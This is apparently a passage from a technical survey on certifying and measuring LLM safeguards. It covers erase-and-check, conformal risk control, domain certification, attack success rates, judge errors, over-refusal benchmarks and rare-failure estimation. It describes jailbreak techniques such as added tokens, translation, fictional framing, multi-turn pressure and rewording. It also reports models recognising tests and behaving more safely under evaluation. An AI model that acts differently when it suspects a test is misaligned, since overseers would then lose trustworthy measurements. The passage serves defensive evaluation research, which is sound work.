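Certificates make smaller claims, and their assumptions are often easier to check. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, consider an attacker who adds tokens to a harmful request to confuse the safeguards. Their method, erase-and-check, runs an ordinary safety filter on the full prompt and on what remains after each allowed erasure of tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

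Suppose a harmful request has five tokens and the attacker adds three at the end. If the system erases up to three tokens from the end, it runs its filter on versions with eight, seven, six and five tokens. The last version is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the system detects the attack despite the added tokens.

In general, let d be the largest number of tokens that the system erases. For harmful prompts P drawn from any fixed set or distribution, and any addition A of at most d tokens,

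detection rate on P + A ≥ detection rate on P

The right-hand side is the filter's accuracy on plain harmful prompts, so the developer can calculate the certificate without running any attacks. On a public set of harmful requests, a filter based on Llama 2 detected 92%. A much smaller classifier, DistilBERT, detected all 120 in its test set after training on other requests from the same collection. Those are the certified rates for the tested prompts, but because DistilBERT was tested on only 120, its true miss rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 2.5%.

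The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The counts below are for a prompt that is 40 tokens long, including any added tokens.

| Where the added tokens may be | Most added tokens covered | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 | About 4.6 million |
| Scattered anywhere | 20 | About 619 billion |

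In tests by Kumar and colleagues, DistilBERT took at most 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover a block of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, the time rose from 0.32 seconds when up to two tokens were erased to 28 seconds when up to six were erased.

More checks mean more chances of a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts and the errors were independent, 21 checks would block about 2% of harmless prompts and 611 would block 46%. But errors on nearly identical texts are not independent, and the team trained DistilBERT on partly erased harmless prompts. It therefore still passed about 98% of harmless prompts when erasing blocks. The Llama 2 filter's accuracy fell faster, and the team stopped at blocks of 12 tokens.

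A faster variant checks a random sample of the erased versions. When it checked 30% of them, it caught more than 90% of prompts from one automated attack that added text at the end. But it has no certificate, because it may skip the version in which exactly the added text is erased.

The guarantee covers every addition up to the limit, including ones nobody has invented yet. It does not cover an attacker who exceeds the limit by even one token, paraphrases or translates the request, or splits the task into harmless parts.

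### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that uses examples to set how strict a safeguard should be. It makes no assumption about how the model works, but it does assume that future prompts resemble the examples.

The developer collects n calibration prompts and runs each through the system. Let θ be the strictness of an output filter, and let Lᵢ(θ) be the loss on prompt i, equal to 1 if a harmful output gets past the filter and 0 otherwise. Raising θ must never increase a loss, which is true when a stricter threshold only blocks more outputs. For a tolerated risk r, the developer chooses the smallest θ that satisfies

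[L₁(θ) + … + Lₙ(θ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ r

The average loss on the next prompt is then at most r.

The extra 1 in the numerator is the worst possible loss on the next prompt, used because the developer does not know the actual loss. If the developer did know it, they could choose the smallest θ that kept the average loss over all n + 1 prompts at or below r. If the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next prompt is no more likely to fail than any other, so its expected loss would also be at most r. Assuming a loss of 1 instead can only make θ stricter, and a stricter filter cannot increase the loss, so the bound still holds.

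With 999 calibration prompts and a tolerated risk of 1%, the number of failures plus one must be no more than 10. The developer therefore picks the most lenient threshold that lets through at most nine harmful outputs.

The method takes little computation, but somebody has to judge every calibration output, and the bound is only as accurate as those judgements. If the judge overlooks half of the harmful outputs, the true rate is about twice the certified one. Certifying a low risk takes a lot of data. For a risk of one in a million, the developer needs at least 999,999 calibration prompts with no failures. The method also does not limit over-refusal, since a filter that blocks everything satisfies the bound.

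The bound holds on average over both the calibration data and the next prompt, so an unlucky calibration set may produce a threshold with a higher risk. Conformal risk control is useful for ordinary traffic, provided the developer recalibrates when the model or its users change. Because the bound is an average over such traffic, it gives no protection against people who deliberately choose prompts that elicit harmful outputs.

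### Domain certification

A bank's customer-service bot does not need to discuss explosives. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) use this kind of limit on subject matter to prove a bound on the probability of any given off-topic response. The bound holds for every prompt, including adversarial ones.

Their method, VALID, combines a capable language model L with a small guide model G. The developer trains G from scratch on text from the permitted subject, so G gives other kinds of text very low probabilities. When a user sends a prompt x, L proposes an answer y of N tokens. The system accepts the answer only if

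log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

where k sets how much more probable the answer may be under L than under G. If the answer fails the test, L tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system abstains.

The guide never reads the prompt, so the prompt cannot change G(y). On any one try, the system can return y only if L proposes it and it passes the test, which requires L(y | x) to be at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Over T tries, the probability of returning y is therefore at most

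2^(kN) · T · G(y)

whatever the prompt.

Suppose k is 2, T is 1 and the answer has 20 tokens. The guide might give each token of a forbidden answer an average probability of 1/64, so G(y) is 2⁻¹²⁰ and the bound is 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. A jailbreak that made L almost certain to propose that answer would not work, because the answer would fail the test. The guide might give each token of a permitted answer a probability of 1/4, in which case the bound is 1 and does not restrict the answer.

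Each bound applies to only one exact output, but an attacker can use any of the many texts that carry the same harmful content. If each of the 20 tokens had 16 acceptable alternatives, there would be 16²⁰ = 2⁸⁰ versions of the forbidden answer. Adding their individual bounds of 2⁻⁸⁰ gives a bound of 1 on the total probability, which guarantees nothing. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that computing the total over all forbidden outputs is intractable, and instead certify the worst single output in a finite test set. The true total may be far lower than the sum of the bounds, but the certificate does not prove it.

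An operator should read the figures as limits on each forbidden response, not on the total. Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that handles ten requests a second, and suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for an operator who can tolerate one forbidden response a year. At that limit, any particular forbidden response would appear at most about once every three years on average. If a million different responses each had that limit, the certificate would allow about 300,000 forbidden responses a year.

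The tests used medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide of 184 million parameters. Questions on other topics, such as geography, served as the forbidden domain. With k set so that the system rejected 10% of genuine medical answers, 95% of the off-topic answers had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. Tighter certificates lowered the score on a medical benchmark, from 73.4% for the uncertified model to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic answer in the test set, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. Allowing more tries recovers some good answers, but it raises the bound in proportion to T and takes more computation.

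Because the guide does not receive the question as input, it can also accept an answer that fits the domain but not the question. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year", which is reasonable if the user asked how often to file a return but bad advice if they asked how often to shower. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

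A small guide is also poor at distinguishing similar sentences with opposite meanings. A medical bot could stay within its certified domain and still recommend a fatal dose. VALID therefore suits narrow services whose worst outputs are far from their subject. For a general-purpose assistant, the permitted domain would have to include chemistry, medicine and computer security, and the guide would have to learn those subjects without learning to give harmful answers about them.

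## Attack success rates and what they measure

No formal guarantee yet covers everything a general-purpose assistant might tell a hostile user, so developers mostly test their safeguards by attacking them and counting the failures. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that a judge scores as producing harmful output. The same model can have a rate of 2% in one test and 60% in another.

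### How one model scores 2% and 60%

A tester chooses a set of harmful requests, the attacks to apply to them, the number of attempts per request, and sampling settings such as temperature. A judge then scores the outputs, and a rule combines the scores into a percentage.

Many studies count a request as a success if any of its attempts works, so their rate is a share of requests and not of attacks. If Q(c) is the query-risk of the prompt c and each prompt gets K independent attempts, this rate is the average over all the prompts of

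1 − (1 − Q(c))^K

Suppose a model has the same odds on every attempt at any request: a 40% chance of refusing, a 58% chance of giving a vague or irrelevant answer, and a 2% chance of giving usable harmful help.

| Attempts per request | Judge counts only usable harmful help | Judge counts anything except a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 45 | 60% | Nearly 100% |

The effect of extra attempts depends on how the risk is spread across requests. If the model always helped with 2% of the requests and never with the others, the attack success rate under the strict judge would be 2% after one attempt and still 2% after 45. Testing each request only once would not distinguish this model from the one in the table.

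The attack success rate also depends on how results from different attacks are combined. Suppose two attack templates each work on a different 30% of requests. The best single template scores 30%, but a tester who uses whichever template works for each request gets 60%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published studies use the name "Top-1" for both kinds of figure.

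These choices can reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. On one model, Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that sets the request in a fictional story succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 responses per request, while the fictional attack could collect only one. When the team allowed each attack up to five responses, the fictional attack succeeded on 66% of requests and the rewriting attack on 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The team also did not repeat the full experiment to see how much the rates vary by chance.

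### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that researchers often compare estimates of different probabilities, as if a medical trial compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

They say a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. To establish this, a tester needs a threat model that defines success, describes the distribution of harmful requests, and states the attacker's resources and constraints. The second is measurement validity, which means that the test requests represent the harm in question and the judge applies the definition of success accurately enough that its mistakes do not favour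 one side.

A 2023 comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B fails the coherence condition because it gave them different numbers of attempts. The researchers' own attack, which varies the model's sampling settings, had a reported success rate of 89%, while a rival that optimises text added to the prompt had 31%. The researchers collected 392 answers per request for their own attack and one for the rival. A request with only a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 answers about 98% of the time.

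Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 answers per request at every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to a small probability, which matters over 49 attempts.

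Simply repeating a request is a hard baseline for jailbreaks to beat. When Llama 2 7B received each of 160 requests 50 times at a high temperature, with no jailbreak, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks that also allowed about 50 attempts, the best scored 88% against this model and most scored below 60%. The five-point gap means little because the two studies used different judges, but there is no evidence that a new jailbreak's wording helps unless it beats repetition with the same number of attempts.

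Those 160 requests also have a validity problem, because some are not clearly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which does not violate the providers' policies on any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in that category as a sign of weak safeguards. Comparing rates between subjects is risky even with better requests, because nobody has calibrated the requests to be equally difficult. A model may look weaker on fraud than on weapons only because the fraud requests were milder.

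According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI kept conditions identical for all four models in its jailbreak search, so differences in requests or attempts can't explain differences in success rates. The comparison can still be skewed if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's.

### Answers that comply but do not help

The crudest judge counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase such as "I cannot". In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks that translate the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic had a 96.0% success rate with this judge, the highest of the eight attack types. When a language model instead rated how specific and convincing the answers were, the success rate of these attacks was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. The team read 50 of the translated answers from Vicuna and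 found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had met the same problem two years earlier. They tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translation into Scots Gaelic, and got mostly empty or incoherent answers. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests that major providers all prohibit and a judge that gives each answer a score of

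(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the judge rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5, then rescales them to between 0 and 1. A non-refusing answer rated 3 for specificity and 5 for being convincing scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. Refusals and answers with no useful detail score 0.

A StrongREJECT score measures help better than the absence of a refusal does, but a convincing answer can score highly and still be wrong. The benchmark also uses only questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, a limit meant to make the results safe to publish. A high score therefore shows that safeguards failed but gives little evidence of uplift.

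*StrongREJECT* also tested whether jailbreaks make a model less capable. It applied 37 jailbreaks to requests sent to a model that would have answered anyway because its safety training had been removed. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers from this one. GPT-4o also did worse on harmless exam questions altered with the same jailbreaks.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology, either by an instruction or by further training, then jailbroke them and marked the results. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

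tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy before

"Accuracy after" counts only the questions that the jailbroken model tried to answer. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The attack with the highest tax, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, had a tax of 91%, leaving an accuracy of about 8%. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance had a tax of almost zero. Anthropic tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4, and the higher tax of the two was 56% on the same scale.

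Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack succeeds and how much it reduces the model's accuracy. The loss of accuracy was no smaller in larger models and no greater on harder problems. They also tested the safety training already in Claude 3.5 Haiku by rewording mathematics problems to involve bombs or drugs. Some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but with accuracy reduced by up to 26%.

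The two studies disagree about that rewriting attack, which was among the most effective on StrongREJECT. One possible reason is that a mathematics problem has a single correct answer, which a small change in wording can alter, while an open question about fraud has many useful answers. The size of the tax for a real weapons project is unknown. A developer should not count on the tax as a safeguard, since some attacks already carried almost no tax on these 2024 models.

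### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Souly and colleagues compared nine automated judges against the median label from five people on 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the search for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 too high on average, and its ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo was roughly the reverse of the human ranking. OpenAI's moderation service scored answers 0.16 too low. StrongREJECT's judge and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark were both within about 0.02 of the human average.

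Which of two judges is stricter can depend on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues used both a language-model judge and a fine-tuned classifier. The fictional attack had a success rate of 37.3% under the language-model judge and 0% under the classifier, while the translation attacks had rates of 2.7% and 62.7%, respectively. The disagreement alone cannot show which judge is wrong, and the researchers had no independent labels to check them against.

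With such labels, a tester can correct the rate. Let t be the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly marks as harmful. If α is the true success rate for single attempts, the expected measured rate is

A = t · α + f · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If t is 90% and f is 30% for one model, its measured rate is 60%. If t is 76% and f is 16% for the other, its rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Solving for α gives

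α = (A − f) / (t − f)

which returns 50% for both. The tester has to estimate t and f from human labels for each model and each type of attack, because attacks that produce garbled text, for instance, may cause more false positives.

The correction is unreliable when successful attacks are rare. Suppose the judge flags 2% of outputs and catches 90% of harmful ones, and human review shows that it wrongly flagged three of 200 harmless outputs. The estimate of f is then 1.5%, and the corrected rate is about 0.6%. But three errors in 200 are consistent with an f from 0.3% to 4.3%, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1.9%.

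Repeated attempts increase false positives as well as real successes. If 1% of harmless answers are wrongly flagged and the errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still have a 63% attack success rate when a single flag in 100 answers counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak. The success rate was 100% by the phrase search, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the language-model judge, compared with about 42% by the researchers' own informal reading. Having people check every flagged answer that decides a result would remove most false positives with modest effort, but it would not find the harmful answers that the judge missed.

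### What AILuminate's grades mean

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, converts failure rates into five grades. In version 1.0, described by Ghosh and colleagues, a system earns Excellent if fewer than 0.1% of its responses violate the benchmark's rules. The other grades compare its violation rate with that of a reference system built from smaller open-weight models. Very Good means less than half the reference rate, Good means between half and one and a half times that rate, Fair means up to three times, and Poor means more than three times. If the reference system violated the rules on 4% of prompts, a system that did so on nearly 2% would still be graded Very Good.

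MLCommons judges the responses with a tuned ensemble of safety models and publishes grades for English and French. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues) introduced a companion benchmark for jailbreaks, which attacks systems with adversarial versions of the prompts and measures resilience as the drop from the ordinary safety score. The drop alone can mislead. A system that falls from 60% safe to 55% has a smaller drop than one that falls from 99% to 90%, but it is much less safe under attack.

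In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which covers text prompts with text answers, three systems earned a rating of Very Good and none earned Excellent. The results do not name the systems, so a buyer cannot use them to choose one. The benchmark tests only single prompts in English, and MLCommons warns that its judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for early 2026, but its June overview still listed the draft version 0.5.

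### One prompt or a conversation

An attacker who meets a refusal can rephrase the request, explain it or approach the subject gradually. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single prompts with conversations on 15 closed models, using 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. The table gives the success rates for seven of the models.

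| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 have almost equal attack success rates on single prompts, but their rates differ by a factor of two in multi-turn conversations. For eight of the 15 models, the single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. An earlier Cisco study of open-weight models found multi-turn rates two to ten times as high as single-turn rates, according to eSecurity Planet's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Ongoing Weaknesses Across Frontier AI Models*.

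The Amazon results show that the gap between single-turn and multi-turn success rates reflects differences between the tests as well as the effect of conversation. An attacker with several turns can open with the best single prompt and stop if it works, so extra turns cannot lower a good attacker's success rate. Nova's rates must therefore have fallen because the two tests used different attacks or requests. The same mismatch may also inflate the increases for other models.

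Conley and Chang also chose prompts partly for their high success rates, and accepted the existing verdicts on which attacks succeeded without rechecking them. They tested the models without the filters a finished product would have. The multi-turn attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, so the study's margins of error are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if every attack were independent. The figures are useful evidence that a ranking based on single-turn attacks can mislead, but weak evidence of how often a deployed service fails. They also predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

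Turning on Grok's reasoning roughly halved its multi-turn attack success rate. Ri and colleagues found that switching reasoning off seldom changed whether smaller open-weight models refused, so the effect may depend on the model or on the length of the conversation. A published rate for "Grok 4.1 Fast" therefore means little unless the tester states whether reasoning was on.

### The other half of the score

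A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so testers need to report over-refusal alongside it, measured with the same model, settings and guardrails.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models refuse safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. It has 250 such prompts, including a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. A set this small is easy to inspect by hand, but developers can also train on it, and a good score may then show only that the model has learned these prompts.

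*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is far larger, with 80,000 borderline prompts that language models produced by rewriting harmful ones. About 1,000 of them form a harder subset. The benchmark also includes 600 toxic prompts, and models that refused more of those tended to refuse more of the harmless prompts too. Automatic rewriting creates the reverse of the dating-app problem, since some prompts labelled harmless may deserve a refusal. *FalseReject* (2025) has 16,000 prompts in 44 categories and adds answers for training, so developers can use it to reduce over-refusal as well as measure it.

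These prompts are deliberately difficult, so they do not measure how often a service fails its ordinary users. The benchmarks are also better suited to evaluating refusal than safe-completion, because a model that withholds the only detail a legitimate user needed may still count as having answered.

Suppose one model has an attack success rate of 2% and an over-refusal rate of 20%, while another has rates of 4% and 3%. The first resists attacks better but refuses more harmless requests, so which one to prefer depends on how harmful a successful attack is compared with an unnecessary refusal. If both models have adjustable thresholds, a tester can set them to the same over-refusal rate and then compare attack success rates, which is fairer than comparing them at the thresholds their developers chose.

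### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that models have become increasingly able to distinguish between the two. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for random guessing.

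Recognition biases a rate only if it changes the answer. Suppose a model recognises a share w of the test prompts and refuses all of those, but gives harmful answers to a share q of the rest. The measured rate is

(1 − w) · q

If a model identifies 75% of test requests as tests and refuses them all, and attacks succeed on 8% of the rest, the tester reports a success rate of 2%. That is a quarter of the rate to expect from similar requests that do not look like tests. The reported rate can also be too high, if the model answers because it treats a scenario as artificial and the answer as harmless.

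The problem is smaller for copied jailbreaks than for requests that look ordinary. A model that becomes cautious whenever a prompt resembles a benchmark will also be cautious when an attacker pastes in a prompt from that benchmark. That caution doesn't extend to an attacker who writes like a normal customer, and few public tests contain prompts of that kind.

Testers cannot rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognised a test, because it may do so without writing that down. They can instead mix harmful requests from real traffic, with personal details removed, into ordinary conversations. A developer with access to the model's internals can also suppress signals associated with recognising tests. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Those tests mostly concerned the model's own conduct, not jailbreaks, but the same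 method could show whether a low attack success rate depends on the model recognising the test.

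## Estimating rare harmful outputs across many queries

A model that passes a test without one failure may still fail in daily use. Suppose a tester sends it 10,000 requests drawn at random from its expected traffic, and the judge finds no harmful output. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For n clean trials, the bound is

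1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model produces no harmful outputs in 10,000 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. With 10,000 similar requests a day, that rate would produce about three harmful outputs daily. Even at that rate, about one such test in 20 would find none by chance. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million takes about three million trials with no harmful outputs.

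The trials also have to be independent draws from the traffic. A tester who tries 100 requests 100 times each has 10,000 results from only 100 requests. If 1% of the traffic consisted of a kind of request that always produced a harmful output, a sample of 100 requests would miss it 37% of the time.

### Predicting the effect of more attempts

For a query-risk Q(c) of 0.001, the chance of at least one harmful output in K = 1,000 tries is 1 − (1 − Q(c))^K, or 63%. The calculation is harder for a set of requests with different, unknown risks. Trying each request 100 times and using the observed share of harmful outputs as its query-risk in this formula tends to give too low an answer. A request with a true risk of 1 in 500 produces nothing harmful in 100 tries about 82% of the time. The tester then records a risk of zero and predicts no harmful output in 1,000 tries, although the true chance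 of at least one is about 86%.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three kinds of attack on two models, using 159 harmful requests and two judges. Straightforward extrapolation from 100 tries per request missed the actual success rate after 1,000 tries by an average of 12 percentage points.

The team cut the error to 1.7 points by assuming that the risks of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A request with no successes in 100 tries then counts as having a low risk, not a risk of zero. Let R(n) be the share of requests that have succeeded at least once after n tries. For a large number of tries N, the model predicts

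R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) · (n/N)^a

where the tester estimates a from the results. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and a is 0.4, about 84% should succeed within 1,000. If a is 0.1, because many requests have risks very close to zero, the figure rises only to 68%.

Some attacks gain more from repetition than others. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the prompt did worse on the first try than one that uses a specially trained model, but it had a higher success rate by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random attack had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the other on 75.2%, according to one of the judges.

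Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had used a similar model to predict several kinds of success, including jailbreaks. They explain that extending a line fitted to the success rates of the first few tries is risky because the early trend may come mostly from easy requests, and the success rate rises more slowly once those have succeeded. They recommend using more of the test attempts on requests that have not yet succeeded, since these determine the success rate after many tries.

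### What 10,000 answers revealed

Angell and colleagues took their 313 plain harmful questions from StrongREJECT and counted an answer as harmful if the benchmark's fine-tuned judge scored it at least 0.75 out of 1. The table compares one answer under greedy decoding with 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
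|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each question gets one greedy answer, but after 10,000 samples they are ten points apart.

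The 74% includes every question that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so it does not mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers harmful questions. The other 26% of questions may not be safe either, because 10,000 clean answers to a question show only that its query-risk is probably below about 3 in 10,000.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Generating 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, but a smaller sample usually misses rare failures. If the query-risk is one in 10,000, 500 samples will contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. They draw answers from a second model that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the difference between the two models.

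Let p be the model under test and q the second model, known as the proposal model. For k answers x₁ to xₖ drawn from q, the estimated query-risk is

Q̂(c) = (1/k) · Σᵢ [p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)] · h(xᵢ; c)

Each harmful answer adds the ratio of its probability under the tested model to its probability under the proposal model, while harmless answers add nothing because h is 0.

Suppose the tested model can give only one harmful answer to a question, with a probability of 0.0001, and the proposal model gives it half the time. Each time the answer appears in a sample from the proposal model, it adds 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 to the total. In 500 samples it should appear about 250 times, for a total of 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the correct risk of 0.0001.

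The estimate is right on average for any proposal model that can produce every harmful answer the tested model can. But a poor proposal model makes individual estimates unreliable. Suppose the tested model has two harmful answers, each with a probability of 0.00005, and the proposal model produces the first in half of its samples but the second in only one in a million. Nearly every run of 500 samples will miss the second answer and give an estimate of about half the true risk. About one run in 2,000 will include it and give an estimate of roughly 0.1, which is a thousand times too high. These rare overestimates make the average correct, but they don't make a single run reliable.

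An ideal proposal model would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the tested model does. Every sample's ratio would then equal the query-risk, so one sample would be enough. Building this model would require already knowing which answers are harmful and how likely each one is.

Angell and colleagues approximate it with a proposal model, which they make by weakening the tested model's internal refusal signal by an adjustable amount. Harmful answers stay rare if they weaken it too little, but if they weaken it too much, the proposal model writes answers that the original would hardly ever give. Two other settings keep the models similar. One mixes their next-token probabilities, and the other switches back to the original model after the opening tokens. The researchers chose all three settings automatically using a tenth of the questions, then used the same proposal model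 for the rest.

With 1,000 samples per question, most of the estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The team reports that its method generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate a risk of about one in 10,000. The method also successfully estimated rates of flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it reduced the number of samples needed most where the behaviour was rarest.

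The ordinary samples are an imperfect check. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 suggest a risk of 0.001, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The comparison also leaves out questions for which 10,000 samples contained nothing harmful. It therefore supports estimates down to roughly one in 10,000, but not the much smaller ones the method produces, such as five in a trillion for one of Phi-4's questions. A value that low could mean that the tested model is very safe on that question, or that the proposal model missed harmful answers the tested model would give.

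### The same question in other words

Estimates that needed less compute let the team test many versions of each question. The team asked xAI's Grok-3 to rewrite each question 25 times, without telling it to make the rewrites more effective. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four questions because of biological risk, which left 309.

Rewording a question sometimes raised its estimated query-risk more than 100,000-fold. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated query-risk was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst of the 25 rewrites. For Llama-3.1-8B, the risk on the same question rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

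Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the increase, so fresh samples are a better test. For each of 100 questions, the team drew 100 new answers to the original and 100 to its worst rewrite.

| Model | Original questions with a harmful answer | Worst rewrites with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The effect is therefore real, though part of it may come from changes in meaning. In one example, the user in the original query openly wants to trick a shop into giving a refund, while in the rewrite the user only admits that missing the deadline was their own fault. Even so, a low query-risk for one wording is poor evidence of the risk when the next person asks for the same thing in different words.

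Angell and colleagues use the whole set of estimates to predict the risk of new queries. Let F(τ) be the share of tested queries with a query-risk of at most τ. If n new queries come from the same source, the chance that at least one has a higher risk is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of tested queries exceed τ, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too. The team estimated F from 30% of its 7,725 rewrites and accurately predicted the worst risks in the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts versions of nearly every question in both parts. The formula also cannot predict a risk higher than the highest among the tested queries. If no tested query has a risk above 20%, F(0.2) is 1, and the predicted chance of exceeding 20% is zero for any number of new queries.

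### Forecasting from a small test

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, offers a way past that limit. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, used it to predict how a model would behave over many more queries than they had tested. They forecast three quantities for n queries c₁ to cₙ:

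- Worst-query risk is the highest query-risk among them, max Q(cᵢ).
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose query-risk exceeds a threshold τ.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output if each query gets one answer, 1 − (1 − Q(c₁)) · … · (1 − Q(cₙ)).

Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can differ greatly for the same model. If 10,000 queries each have a 0.01% risk, the worst-query risk is only 0.01% and the behaviour frequency at a 50% threshold is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one query has a 90% risk and the rest have none, the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk are both 90%, and the behaviour frequency at the same threshold is one in 10,000. Blocking a single query would eliminate the risk in the second case but barely reduce the aggregate risk in the first.

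The forecast begins by converting each query-risk into a score,

ψ = −log(−log Q(c))

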